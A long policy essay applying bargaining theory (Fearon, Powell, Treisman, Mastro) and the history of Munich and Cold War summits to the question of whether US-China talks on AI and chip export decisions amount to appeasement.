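The outcome is different if the prize has no effect on power, so that p stays at 0.5 whatever the rival holds. Fearon makes this comparison in his conclusion, although it departs from his main model, in which a side that owns everything is certain to win. Fighting is again worth 3 to the defender, the same as keeping 0.3 of the prize for ever. The rival therefore takes a single step to 0.5 + c(1 − d) = 0.7 and stops. The defender's chance of winning has not fallen, so it would fight over anything more.

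So the defender concedes much more slowly when what it concedes adds to the rival's power, taking ten rounds to lose what it would otherwise have given up in one. It resists more because it knows that further demands will follow, but it still ends up with nothing.

At the start, though, the defender would have no preference between the two futures. Both are worth 3 to it, because in both the rival leaves it exactly as well off as if it had fought. The worst losses of the slide come late, and when d is 0.9, a loss in round 16 counts for only about a fifth as much as the same loss today. Someone who cares about the country's position in twenty years could reasonably be horrified by a slide that its government finds acceptable. A more patient government would also concede more slowly. Raising d to 0.99 shrinks each slice from 0.02 to 0.0002.

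### Where the slide stops

Most things a state could concede can be partly converted into power. Fearon covers these cases by letting the slope of p(x) vary. The slope is how much the rival's chance of winning rises as its share grows. If the slope is 0.5, an extra tenth of the prize raises that chance by five percentage points. The table applies his formula to the same example, with both sides starting at half.

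| Slope of p(x) | Rival's share after one round | Where the rival's share ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no effect on power) | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.56 | about 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| 1 (chance of winning equals share) | 0.52 | 1.00 |

When the slope is below 1, the concessions slow and eventually stop. The defender's share shrinks faster than its chance of winning a war, so fighting becomes more attractive compared with keeping what is left. At a slope of 0.5, a defender left with a tenth of the prize would still win a war three times in ten, and at that point it refuses to concede any more.

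Fearon calls this outcome stable, but it can still be bad for the defender. How bad depends heavily on the cost of fighting, c. If c were 0.5 instead of 2, the slide at a slope of 0.5 would stop at 0.6, and the defender would keep most of what it has.

When the slope is above 1, small gains produce large shifts in power, which lead to further gains. With a slope of 2 and the other numbers unchanged, the tipping point is a share of 0.3. A rival that starts with more than that ends up with everything, while one that starts with less has to make concessions itself, even though it makes all the offers. Fearon writes that after each step the new situation is "the same as the old only worse".

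He also showed that the broad difference between stable and unstable cases holds regardless of who makes the offers. Under almost any bargaining procedure that lets either side choose to fight, stable cases move towards a rough balance, while unstable ones move towards the near-elimination of whichever side starts clearly behind.

The exception is the row of the table where p(x) = x and the defender loses everything. In that case, neither side would ever rather fight than keep its current share for good. The defender loses everything only because the rival alone makes take-it-or-leave-it demands. Fearon conjectured that if both sides had to agree to any change, a division that neither would fight to overturn would last.

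All of this assumes that power shifts smoothly. Suppose instead that a river protects the defender's capital, and a rival with a foothold on the capital's side would almost certainly win a war. Fearon found that the defender may then fight rather than give up even a small strip of land there. The rival would like to promise to stop at the strip, but both sides know it would have a strong incentive to break that promise once it was across the river.

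### Reasons to yield anyway

In Fearon's model, the defender knows exactly what its rival wants, but governments usually don't. *Uncertainty, Shifting Power, and Appeasement* (Powell 1996) studies a declining state that is unsure what a rising one wants, with Britain in the 1930s as the example. If the rising state wants only a few things, the declining state would rather grant them than go to war. But if it wants everything, the declining state would rather fight, and should do so early, while it is still fairly strong.

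Standing firm at once therefore improves the declining state's odds in any war that follows, but it also raises the chance of an unnecessary war. Powell found that the declining state will generally make a series of concessions. As Treisman describes the model, the state gives up some advantage with these concessions in return for a chance to learn about the rival's aims.

Making a concession to learn about a rival's aims can be reasonable, but only if the defender does learn something. A rival would accept the concession whether its aims were modest or unlimited, so the defender learns more from what the rival asks for next. It therefore needs to decide beforehand which requests would change its mind. The defender also risks less when the early concessions add little to the rival's power.

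Treisman's own argument starts from Machiavelli's caveat that his warning applies to a ruler with one enemy, and that a ruler with several may do better to buy one off. Fighting uses up a ruler's army and treasury, whereas the chain store in the reputation models can fight any number of price wars without getting weaker.

For example, a state might face two challengers, one after the other. If it is tough and has not yet fought, it wins the first fight, gaining 1.5 from the dispute and losing 1 from the fighting, for a net gain of 0.5. (These illustrative numbers satisfy the conditions of Treisman's model.) If the first fight halves what the state can win in the second, a second fight would gain it only 0.75 and still lose it 1, so even a tough state would not fight again. The second challenger can work this out and attacks. A state that yields to the first challenger is still at full strength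 when the second decides whether to attack, so its threat to fight is believable.

Yielding also reveals less about a state than the chain-store argument implies. If even a tough state would have had good reason to yield to the first challenger, the second cannot conclude from the concession that the state is weak. Yielding works as a strategy only if the second challenger already thinks the state is probably tough (with these numbers, at least a 60% chance), so a state that everyone already considers weak cannot use it.

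Late Victorian Britain is Treisman's main example. From 1895 it backed down in one dispute after another with the United States, over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, the right to build a canal across Central America, and the boundary of Alaska. The *Saturday Review* objected that "perpetual surrender only means further demands". But in 1898, two years after Britain's retreat over Venezuela, French and British expeditions confronted each other at Fashoda in the Sudan. The Royal Navy mobilised, and France gave way.

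Spain under Philip IV did the opposite and fought for its reputation wherever anyone challenged it. A war over the succession in Mantua, in northern Italy, used up money that Spain needed against the Dutch, and funding for its forces in the Netherlands fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million over the next five years. The Dutch captured the Spanish treasure fleet in 1628. By 1640 the crown could not deter revolts in Catalonia and Portugal.

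Treisman says that these cases illustrate his argument but do not test it. Other people could pick cases that support the opposite view. Still, Fashoda is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single retreat must set off a string of challenges.

His model doesn't fully cover AI, because it assumes that a challenger grows no stronger when it gets its way. That assumption is reasonable for a strip of jungle on the Venezuelan border. The United States also has several challengers and limited resources, so it might sensibly give way to Beijing on tariffs or the wording of a statement. Advanced chips are different, because they would make its strongest rival more powerful.

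### Chips, alert lines and conversation

None of these theorists was writing about AI, so applying their models to it means deciding what the variables stand for. For chips, the prize could be the advantages that come from leading in AI, and p(x) could be China's chance of getting its way in a later confrontation. The slope of p(x) is then clearly above zero, because some of the AI models China ran on the extra chips would help it in cyber operations, weapons design or industry.

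Nobody knows how steep the slope is. It could be above 1 if extra computing power speeds up AI research, which then produces still better AI. But the short life of chips suggests a gentler slope, since they are outdated within a few years while land keeps its military value for generations. Each imported chip also adds less if Chinese firms can soon make good ones themselves. Fearon's argument supports a critic's claim that one chip licence could lead to the loss of the whole American lead only if the slope is steep, or at least if refusing would do serious harm.

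Refusing a chip request also does the United States much less harm than going to war. In the model, the rival takes something and the defender must fight to get it back, whereas China can get an export licence only if Washington grants it. This is close to the arrangement under which Fearon expected a division to last. Here c is the harm from Chinese retaliation, and China's controls on rare earths showed that retaliation can hurt. The United States could therefore protect its chip controls partly by finding other suppliers of rare earths, which would lower c.

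An alert line is very unlikely to lead to further concessions, because it gives China almost nothing it could use to extract them. Agreeing to one also doesn't make Washington look weak, since even a hardline government would want to be told if a strange attack on its banks was an accident.

These models deal with concessions and hardly include conversation. The competitors in Kreps and Wilson's game learn about the chain only from its actions, and the two states in Fearon's model have nothing to discuss because they already know everything. The models can therefore support a warning against selling chips, but they give no reason to think that a meeting about AI accidents makes a sale more likely, so critics of the talks have to establish that link in some other way. The models don't help defenders much either. A government with unlimited aims would have every reason to describe them as modest,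 so defenders can't count on talks to reveal China's aims while giving up less than in Powell's series of concessions.

Fearon's model also has a fixed prize, so whatever the rival gains, the defender loses. Part of the danger from AI does not work this way. Suppose each side holds half of the prize, and an accident would destroy a fifth of the total, leaving each with 0.4 instead of 0.5. A warning that prevented the accident would save each side 0.1 without either conceding anything. But if one government feared the accident much more than the other did, the calmer one could still demand concessions in return for its cooperation.

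## The comparison with Munich

The Munich conference of September 1938 is the best-known historical warning against talking to a rival. Unlike the formal models, it involved talks as well as concessions. Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany three times in fifteen days, and on the third visit he and the French premier, Édouard Daladier, agreed to let Adolf Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia.

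### What Hitler got and what he promised

About three million German speakers lived in Czechoslovakia, most in the Sudetenland, a border region where mountains and forts protected the country against Germany. Hitler claimed the region in the name of self-determination, the principle that peoples should choose their own state, and planned to invade by 1 October. France had a treaty obligation to defend Czechoslovakia but would not fight without Britain, which had no such obligation.

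Chamberlain first met Hitler on 15 September at Berchtesgaden. Britain and France then pressed the Czechoslovak government to give up the districts where Germans were the majority. When Chamberlain returned to Germany a week later to say that it had agreed, Hitler told him this was no longer enough and soon demanded that the German army occupy the districts at once. Opinion in the British cabinet hardened. On 27 September Chamberlain's envoy, Horace Wilson, warned Hitler that Britain would support France if it came to war.

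Two days later the leaders of Germany, Italy, Britain and France met in Munich and settled on terms almost identical to Hitler's second set of demands. Czechoslovakia had no seat at the conference. Britain and France told its government to accept the terms or fight alone.

In return, Hitler promised to go no further and signed a statement that Britain and Germany wished never to fight each other again. This was technically an agreed return, but he was only promising not to seize more of someone else's country, and once he held the forts, the Czechoslovak government could not make him keep his word. In March 1939 his troops occupied the rest of the Czech lands. In September he invaded Poland, and Britain and France declared war.

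*The Ghost of Munich* (Logevall and Osgood, 2010) argues that Chamberlain was wrong to agree to what he did at Munich, but not to go there. The order of events mostly supports this view. Six months before Chamberlain first flew to Germany, Britain's military chiefs had advised that they could do nothing to stop Germany from overrunning Czechoslovakia, according to their assessment quoted in *Appeasement Reconsidered* (Record, 2005), a study for the US Army War College. Britain and France had also let German troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936 and let Hitler annex Austria in March 1938, without holding a conference either time.

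Britain also made its clearest threat of the crisis at Wilson's meeting with Hitler. Hitler dropped his plan for an immediate invasion and later told Hermann Göring, "at the last moment I thought the British fleet would shoot."

Critics of talks can still point to Chamberlain's second visit to Hitler. Hitler increased his demands after Chamberlain had agreed to the earlier ones in principle and tied his own reputation to a peaceful result. A prime minister who had stayed in London might have conceded just as much, but he would have found it easier to stop.

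### Wishful thinking or buying time

Historians still disagree about what Chamberlain hoped to achieve. In the traditional account, he believed that Hitler had limited grievances and that satisfying them would keep the peace. Record largely agrees, and thinks misjudging Hitler's intentions was perhaps the most important cause of appeasement. Chamberlain could not imagine that any European leader would risk another war like the First World War. Until March 1939, Hitler had openly claimed only places where German speakers lived, and many people in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had treated Germany unjustly.

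Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, reject this account. They distinguish three reasons for appeasing a rival: to settle its grievances for good, to calm a lesser enemy while facing a greater one, or to put off a war until one is better armed. They think Britain was mainly putting off a war. Its leaders understood the Nazi threat, believed that the military balance had tipped towards Germany by 1936, and expected rearmament to tip it back by the end of the decade.

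Much of what Record describes fits their view. Britain controlled a quarter of the world but had about a tenth of the world's manufacturing strength. In 1935 a defence committee warned that it could not foresee a time when Britain could fight Germany, Italy and Japan at once. In 1938 the air force was still rearming, and the government had overruled the force's commanders to buy more fighters and fewer bombers. Those fighters, guided by radar, defended Britain in 1940.

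Other facts fit less well with the idea that Chamberlain expected a war. He waited until February 1939 to commit troops to the continent, and then authorised only four divisions for the first two months or so. Germany fielded 103 that September. Chamberlain's policy also changed abruptly after German troops marched into Prague, as if he had learned something new about Hitler. Barros, Imlay and colleagues argued the question with Ripsman and Levy in the same journal, in *Debating British Decisionmaking toward Nazi Germany in the 1930s* (2009). Chamberlain may have hoped for peace while some of his advisers planned for war.

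Whatever the motive, a delay helps only the side that gains more from it, and Germany gained a great deal. In September 1938 it had 37 divisions, five of them facing France, while Czechoslovakia had 35, plus five more in its fortresses. By the following spring Germany held the forts and enough Czech equipment for 20 new divisions, and Czech factories raised German arms production by 15 percent. Stalin, who had been nominally allied with both France and Czechoslovakia, made a pact with Hitler in August 1939. Some German generals had also discussed overthrowing Hitler if he ordered the invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1938, though nobody knows whether they would have gone through with it.

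It is hard to say which side gained more from the year between Munich and the war, because Britain's air defences proved so valuable. Record reports that most historians think Germany could have beaten Czechoslovakia in 1938, though less easily than it beat Poland a year later.

Record also doubts that firmness would have kept the peace. Hitler wanted a racial empire in eastern Europe and could not get it without a war, so threats could delay him but not change his aims. Record calls him both "unappeasable" and "undeterrable". If that is right, the most Britain and France could have gained by refusing in 1938 was a war on better terms. This is a serious argument against what they did, but it applies only to a rival who will start a war whatever anyone offers.

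### How the comparison has done as a forecast

People who call a negotiation another Munich are also predicting that the rival will take what it is given and then demand more. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions. The Washington Post's *Trump’s stance toward Russia isn’t appeasement. It may be even worse* (2018) collects charges of appeasement from four Cold War summits, and the table adds the talks with Iran.

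| Talks | What critics feared | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's visit to the US, 1959 | He would go home convinced that the West was dying | Crises over Berlin in 1961 and Cuba in 1962, but West Berlin stayed free |
| Richard Nixon's Moscow summit and the first nuclear arms limits, 1972 | Americans would lower their guard, "possibly fatally" | No attack; the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991 |
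| Jimmy Carter's summit and a second arms treaty, 1979 | A repeat of Britain in the 1930s | The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan that December, and the US Senate never approved the treaty |
| Ronald Reagan's summit and missile treaty, 1987 | Reagan was another Chamberlain | Both sides destroyed their missiles, and Soviet control of eastern Europe ended in 1989 |
| Nuclear talks with Iran, 2013–15 | "Worse than Munich" | Iran kept to the main limits until after the US withdrew in 2018, then broke them |

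The forecasts about Reagan were the least accurate. In 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that banned their countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles. The Conservative Caucus, an American pressure group, ran a full-page newspaper advertisement that put photographs of the two men beside those of Chamberlain and Hitler. Its head, Howard Phillips, called Reagan a "useful idiot for Soviet propaganda". The writer Norman Podhoretz, who had compared Reagan to Chamberlain in 1983, warned less than two years before the Berlin Wall fell that the danger was greater than ever.

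Under the treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and each side inspected the other's work. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying that Russia had built a missile the treaty banned. Critics can fairly count this against the treaty, but the withdrawal came more than 25 years after the missiles were destroyed, and the Soviet government was gone by then.

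Logevall and Osgood, who are arguing for negotiation, credit Reagan's diplomacy with giving Gorbachev enough security to go ahead with reform. But Reagan also carried out the largest peacetime military build-up in American history. The treaty therefore shows that a president can negotiate while building up his forces, but it is weaker evidence about what happens when a government negotiates and disarms.

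The Iranian case is harder to judge. In May 2008 President George W. Bush told Israel's parliament that history had repeatedly discredited "the false comfort of appeasement". Barack Obama, then running for president, had said he was willing to meet the leaders of Iran and other hostile states without preconditions. He negotiated with Iran as president, and during the talks John Culberson, a Republican congressman from Texas, tweeted the verdict quoted in the table.

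Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted international inspections and limits on enriching uranium, and other countries lifted sanctions. After Donald Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, Iran began to exceed the limits, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium close to weapons grade. Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Supporters of the deal blame the American withdrawal for what followed. Opponents reply that many limits would have expired anyway and that sanctions relief gave Iran money for its armed allies. Because the United States left while Iran was still keeping the main limits, nobody can know whether the opponents' forecast would have come true.

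Leaders have also used Munich to justify going to war. According to the Quincy Institute's *Appeasement Is Underrated*, President Harry Truman invoked it over Korea and the British prime minister Anthony Eden over Suez. Later US presidents invoked it over Vietnam and Iraq. A writer in The New Republic claimed that every such use in more than 70 years had led to disaster.

That goes too far. In 1990, George H. W. Bush compared Saddam Hussein with the dictators of the 1930s, and an American-led coalition then drove Iraq out of Kuwait. Even the History News Network's *Why Most Everyone Gets Munich Wrong*, which argues that Americans have over-learned the lesson, defends the American interventions over Kuwait and in the Balkans. Critics of Western passivity made the same comparison after Russia attacked Georgia in 2008 and Ukraine in 2014, and the full-scale invasion of 2022 proved them right.

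These cases are too few and too varied to give a meaningful success rate. Still, the forecasts did badly on negotiated weapons limits and better when a state had seized land and faced few consequences. This pattern weakens the objection to talks more than the objection to leaving aggression unpunished.

### Why leaders keep using it

In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the role of historical comparisons in the American decision to escalate in Vietnam in 1965. President Lyndon Johnson and his advisers compared Vietnam with Munich, Korea, and the French defeat at Dien Bien Phu in 1954. Khong argued that they used these comparisons to reach their decision, not just to justify it afterwards. In his account, they drew on past cases to judge what kind of problem they had, how much was at stake and what to do about it. They also used them to judge how likely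 each option was to work, whether it was right and what might go wrong.

According to Khong, leaders often choose these cases badly, picking one that comes easily to mind and looks similar on the surface, and then discounting evidence that doesn't fit. Johnson later told the historian Doris Kearns that by leaving Vietnam he would have been "doing exactly what Chamberlain did". But Record points out that North Vietnam wanted only the former French colonies around it.

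Anyone who calls the US-China talks on AI another Munich is judging that China's aims are like Hitler's, that the survival of the United States is at stake, and that Washington should refuse. Each of these judgments needs its own evidence. Defenders of the talks can make the same mistake when they cite Reagan's talks with Gorbachev, since Xi Jinping may not be another Gorbachev.

The comparison also persists because of electoral politics. Logevall and Osgood found that politicians of both parties used it for decades because voters reward toughness. After Vietnam, Democrats grew wary of using it but stayed vulnerable to it, so Republicans found it easier to negotiate with enemies. On that account, Trump can hold AI talks at less political risk than a Democratic president might have faced.

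### The charge in the debate over China

Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 brought the comparison into American policy on China. The conservative activist Phyllis Schlafly likened him to Chamberlain. Logevall and Osgood, writing in 2010, counted the visit as a success, partly because they believed that trade had made China more liberal. That belief looks much less plausible now, and many of today's critics consider it the original mistake.

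Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican who chaired the House committee on competition with China, called the Biden administration's renewed meetings with Beijing "zombie engagement", which he saw as reviving a policy that had already failed. In a 2024 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, argued that Washington should try to win the competition with China instead of managing it. They worried that diplomacy meant to encourage cooperation would lead to complacency.

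This charge differs from appeasement in Treisman's sense, which means unilateral concessions made to avoid or delay a conflict. A complacent government may concede nothing and still fail to prepare. Meetings on AI risk could have that effect if officials treated them as a substitute for defences against Chinese cyberattacks. The combination of talks and new chip restrictions in November 2026 suggests that the talks had not yet had this effect, at least on chip policy.

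Complaints about American chip sales to China come closer to Treisman's definition. In August 2025, an article in The Free Press (2025) opposed letting Nvidia sell China its H20, a weaker chip than the H200. It compared the sales to the "naive belief" of the late 1990s that trade would make China freer and friendlier, and warned against giving adversaries "the tools to beat us".

The Trump administration went further that December and allowed sales of the H200. The terms, set out in ETO's *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, limited the sales to approved Chinese customers with licences and gave the US government 25 percent of the revenue. The Washington Examiner's *Nvidia sellout to China threatens US national security* pointed out that on the same day the Justice Department had called these chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". Critics came from both parties. Republican Senator Josh Hawley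 has argued for reducing China's access to American hardware, and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren warned that the sales risked "turbocharging" China's bid for technological and military dominance.

Whether these sales were appeasement depends on why Washington allowed them. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) attributes them to fear of disruption to trade and argues that the United States got little in return. If that is right, the H200 decision comes close to appeasement in Treisman's sense, although it was meant to avoid a trade conflict rather than a war. But the article also doubts that the chips will fundamentally change China's computing power, and says that China does not want them.

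ITIF, a technology policy think tank in Washington, gives a different reason for selling chips to China. It argues that keeping American chips out gives Chinese chipmakers a protected market and so speeds up their progress (ITIF 2025). A government that sold chips for this reason would be trying to hold China back rather than appease it, even if it was wrong about the effect.

Washington took both decisions in 2025, more than a year after its last formal AI talks with Beijing and well before the next. AI dialogue therefore cannot have caused them, though trade negotiations may have. By December 2026, part of the dispute in Congress was about chips that had reached China without permission. Touchberry (2026) reported in *Huang faces bipartisan criticism for claiming ignorance on China chip exports* that lawmakers were unconvinced when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, blamed bad actors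 in a complex supply chain. Smuggled chips help China as much as licensed ones do, but, like stolen secrets, they are not a concession.

People who invoke Munich worry about agreeing to the wrong thing, but some critics of the AI talks worry about a failure to agree. In *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety*, Prescott (2026) complained that the September summit in Washington produced too little. He thought it might be remembered as "a fatal blunder" because the two governments and the AI industry had chosen ceremony over action.

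Defenders of engagement object to treating appeasement and confrontation as the only options. A writer in Responsible Statecraft, a magazine that favours restraint in foreign policy, argued that people who see every adversary as an existential enemy, to be confronted at every step, help to bring about the catastrophe they fear. This is a fair warning against treating all rivals as Hitler, but it is little help in deciding how to respond to a particular request for chips.

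### How well the comparison fits AI

The Sudetenland was valuable to Hitler partly because of what it let him do next. Without the forts there, Czechoslovakia could barely defend itself, much like the capital in Fearon's model once the enemy has crossed the river. Warning a rival about an AI accident gives it hardly any advantage of this kind, whereas supplying it with chips is more like handing over the forts.

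The two governments also share some of the danger from AI, as analysts told ABC News in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). This is less different from 1938 than it first seems, because Chamberlain also thought that he and Hitler shared a danger. He wrongly assumed that nobody could want another great war.

So it matters whether Beijing really fears AI accidents, and the evidence is mixed. Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay under human control. But days before the September summit, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun dismissed American warnings about AI as "fear-mongering". Many in China saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt by America to keep its lead, according to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026). Whether Beijing uses the incident channel is a modest test, because a government worried about accidents has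 reason to use it.

Defenders of the talks often point out that Hitler was set on conquest, while China's aims are uncertain. They should be careful with this argument, because Hitler's aims also looked uncertain at the time. He had written about conquering land in the east, but Hjalmar Schacht, who ran Germany's central bank, recalled that nobody took his antisemitism seriously before he came to power. Writing in 2005, Record thought it was unclear how far China's ambitions extended beyond Taiwan.

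A safer question is how much the United States would regret a step if China's aims turned out to be very bad. It might badly regret selling chips to China, but hardly setting up a telephone line.

Stephen Rock defines appeasement broadly enough to cover much ordinary diplomacy, and he sets two conditions for using it. The rival must not be unalterably committed to the conduct one wants to change, and one must be able to offer something that would satisfy the rival. Hitler met neither condition. China might meet both on AI accidents, because a government can want fewer of them without giving up any other ambition. It is much less clear that any number of chips would satisfy a government that wants to lead the world in AI.

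The balance of power is different too. Chamberlain thought his forces were inadequate against three potential enemies, whereas the United States leads in advanced chips and, according to the administration, in AI. Winston Churchill, who had denounced Munich, said in 1950 that appeasement from strength could be "magnanimous and noble", though it was futile from weakness and fear. But American strength is uneven, because China can restrict rare earths. If The National Interest is right about the H200, fear of such restrictions has already influenced American policy.

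The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 may be a better warning for AI negotiators than Munich. It allowed Germany to build a navy up to 35 percent as large as Britain's. Because Germany was starting almost from nothing, the limit left it free to build as fast as it could for years. The agreement also broke the Treaty of Versailles and shocked the French, whom Britain had not consulted. Hitler repudiated it four years later. An agreement that capped Chinese AI training far above what China's chips could support would have the same flaw, because American companies might have to hold back at once while Chinese ones carried on as before.

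The critics' comparison with Munich holds best on one point, that a leader may be tempted to accept poor terms at a summit in order to be celebrated as a peacemaker. Crowds in Britain and Germany cheered Chamberlain as the man who had saved the peace. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, appealed to the desire for such praise before the September summit when he told *Fortune* that Trump and Xi could win the Nobel Peace Prize for a deal on AI safety.

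Neither leader took up the idea. Trump replied on social media that the only guardrail the country needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and he and Xi held their state dinner without agreeing on limits. After Trump's 2018 meeting with Vladimir Putin, The Washington Post observed that a summit held purely for show differs from appeasement because nobody makes a substantive concession. The temptation to concede would be greater if a deal were nearly finished and only one Chinese request stood in the way.

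Britain's fear of bombing is another parallel. In 1938 British intelligence estimated that Germany had 1,963 combat-ready fighters and bombers, but it had 1,194. Many people in Britain also expected bombing to destroy London at the start of a war, though Germany had built its air force mainly to support its army. This exaggerated fear made concessions seem less harmful than they were. A government that overestimated the danger from AI could likewise concede too much for a safety agreement. But AI could turn out to be as dangerous as governments fear, and then refusing a fair agreement might be the worse mistake.

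At Munich, Britain and France gave Hitler another country's land. The closest equivalent would be for Washington to sacrifice Taiwan's security by weakening its support for the self-governing island, which Beijing claims, in return for promises about AI that China could withdraw at any time. Neither government's published results from the September summit mention such a trade.

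## Whether an offer to talk looks like weakness

Critics of the AI talks worry that even an offer to meet, with no concessions, could lead Beijing to conclude that Washington is weak, or at least anxious for a deal, and to ask for more than it otherwise would. Political scientists call such a conclusion an adverse inference and have studied it mainly in wars, where looking weak can do the most harm.

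### Why states at war refuse to talk

Oriana Skylar Mastro's *The Costs of Conversation* (2019) gives the fullest account. In her theory, before a government at war agrees to talk, it considers whether the enemy would take its willingness as a sign that it is losing strength or nerve and, if so, what the enemy could do in response, such as sending more troops or bombing new targets. The government will talk only once it thinks that it has shown enough strength and that the enemy has little capacity to escalate. Until then it refuses, or sets preconditions that amount to refusing.

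North Vietnam's behaviour fits this closely. In the first three years of the war, the United States made more than 2,000 attempts to open talks, and Hanoi ignored or rejected them all. Mastro and Siegel, in *Talking to the Enemy* (2023), use captured party documents and interviews to show that Hanoi always meant to talk eventually. But American troop numbers in Vietnam had grown from 16,300 at the end of 1963 to over 400,000 three years later. Hanoi's leaders feared that if they agreed to meet under that pressure, Washington would decide it was working and add more. They had good reason, since the officials in Washington who favoured talks were discussing how to combine them with military pressure.

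In January 1968 communist forces attacked 36 of South Vietnam's 44 provincial capitals in the Tet Offensive. The offensive failed militarily, but it shocked Americans who had heard that the enemy was nearly beaten. On 31 March President Lyndon Johnson limited the bombing of the North and announced that he would not run for re-election. Hanoi agreed to talk three days later, although Johnson had not met its preconditions. American officials and commanders considered whether Hanoi had agreed out of weakness and firmly concluded that it had not.

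Hanoi agreed to talks after Johnson cut back the bombing, but that concession alone doesn't explain why, because he had paused the bombing before without getting talks. This time he was less able to escalate, and Hanoi knew from press leaks that he had turned down a request for 206,000 more troops.

During its 1962 border war with India, China was winning easily but offered talks throughout. Its intelligence had concluded before the attack that India could do little to escalate, so China had little to lose by seeming eager to talk. India refused to talk until Chinese troops withdrew. Reiter, Parameswaran and colleagues (2019), in *Book Review Roundtable*, a set of responses to Mastro's book, add that India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, was meanwhile asking President John F. Kennedy for military help, probably to gain the strength he lacked.

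In the Korean War, both main opponents hesitated to offer talks. American officials wondered in July 1950 whether an offer would only bring "more pressure", and Chinese leaders feared that the United States would start bombing targets inside China. Armistice talks began only after a year of fighting.

These cases all come from Asia between 1950 and 1968, but refusing to talk is common elsewhere. Mastro and Siegel found that in over half of the wars between states since the Second World War, at least one side refused to talk throughout.

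### How a small cost can prevent talks altogether

Mastro and Siegel also built two formal models. In the first, states A and B are at war over a prize worth 1. A is willing to talk, and B decides whether to talk too. If B agrees, A makes one offer, which B can accept or reject. If B refuses to talk or rejects the offer, the war continues.

B can expect 1 − p − c from fighting, where p is A's chance of winning and c is the damage the war does to B. A does not know c. Agreeing to talk also lowers B's payoff by a small amount, κ, because of what A infers from it.

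Suppose, for illustration, that p is 0.5 and that B would agree to talk only if its cost of war were at least 0.2. When B agrees, A learns that B's cost is at least 0.2. A state with a cost of exactly 0.2 would get 0.3 by fighting, so A offers only 0.3. If κ is 0.01, that state ends up with 0.29 and would have done better to stay away. But if states with that cost stay away, A infers that any state still willing to talk has a higher cost, and it lowers its offer. States with slightly higher costs then drop out for the same reason, and so on until no state talks.

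So in this model, any cost above zero prevents talks, unless some states would surrender everything. With no cost, the states that suffer most from the war do talk. If B has all the bargaining power, only a high enough cost rules out talks.

The second model replaces κ with an option for A to escalate, which works only against a fragile B. Suppose escalating would raise A's chance of beating a fragile B from 0.5 to 0.7, and A would give up 0.08 to do it. If A thinks there is a 35 percent chance that B is fragile, its average gain from escalating is 0.35 × 0.2 = 0.07. That is less than 0.08, so A does not escalate. If B then offers to talk and A raises its estimate to 50 percent, the gain rises to 0.10, and A escalates.

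A state can safely offer to talk if its enemy would lose too much by escalating. It can also do so if it has first shown its resilience in a way that would be too damaging for a fragile state to copy, as Hanoi did with the Tet Offensive. A state already known to be fragile may offer talks as well, since its enemy will escalate whether or not it offers.

In this second model, B suffers only from what A does after drawing the inference, so if A thinks less of B but cannot act on that opinion, B is not harmed much.

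### Does the other side really infer weakness?

Mastro's cases show that leaders fear looking weak if they offer talks, but she gives much less evidence that their enemies would have seen them as weak. Dan Reiter, a respondent in the roundtable, asked whether the idea might be "the diplomatic equivalent of an urban myth". He suggested that historians study what leaders concluded when an enemy proposed talks, and that researchers test the idea in laboratory experiments.

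Some states have taken an enemy's offer to talk as a sign of weakness. Germany worded its 1916 peace offer to sound confident, but the Allies rejected it and took it as a sign that Germany was in difficulty, according to Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025). In December 1877, the Ottoman Empire told the European powers that the time had come for peace with Russia. Five days later it sent a second note to explain that it was not approaching them "as a vanquished State". Russian troops kept advancing and reached the capital by the end of January. But Russia had just captured 43,000 Ottoman soldiers at Plevna, so it could tell it was winning without the Ottoman notes.

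Leaders may also pay less attention to an opponent's past conduct than people assume. In *Calculating Credibility* (2005), the political scientist Daryl Press studied how leaders judged their opponents' threats in the crises before the Second World War, over Berlin between 1958 and 1961, and over Cuba in 1962. Press found that when German leaders discussed whether Britain and France would fight, they mostly argued about military strength and interests, although Hitler did cite their retreat at Munich, telling his generals in August 1939 that he had seen his enemies there and that they were worms. In the Berlin crises, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev repeatedly let his deadlines pass, yet Western officials took his threats more seriously as Soviet power grew.

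By contrast, Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo found in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), using data on military disputes, that states that had backed down were more likely to face new challenges than states that had stood firm. Both findings may be right, because Press looked at crises that had already begun, whereas a reputation for backing down might matter most when a rival is deciding whether to start one.

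If Press is right, an offer to meet should hardly affect how a rival judges a state whose power and interests have not changed. If Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo are right, governments should be careful about backing down in disputes, but proposing a meeting does not involve backing down.

### Talks that one side does not want to succeed

A rival can also accept an offer of talks for reasons unrelated to the other side's weakness. *Words of War* calls a negotiation sincere if the parties want an agreement, even if they never reach one. It calls a negotiation insincere if at least one party is using the talks for something else, such as gaining time to rearm or shifting blame for the war.

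Min collected data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The two sides were negotiating, directly or through a mediator, on 17 percent of war days. He could not observe whether the two sides were negotiating sincerely, so he compared talks they had sought themselves with talks that outsiders had pushed them into.

| Who wanted the talks | Rounds of talks | Rounds that ended the war | Change in number of battles during talks |
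|---|---|---|---|
| The states at war | 113 | 38 (34%) | 43% fewer |
| Mainly outsiders | 76 | 11 (14.5%) | 6% fewer (not statistically significant) |

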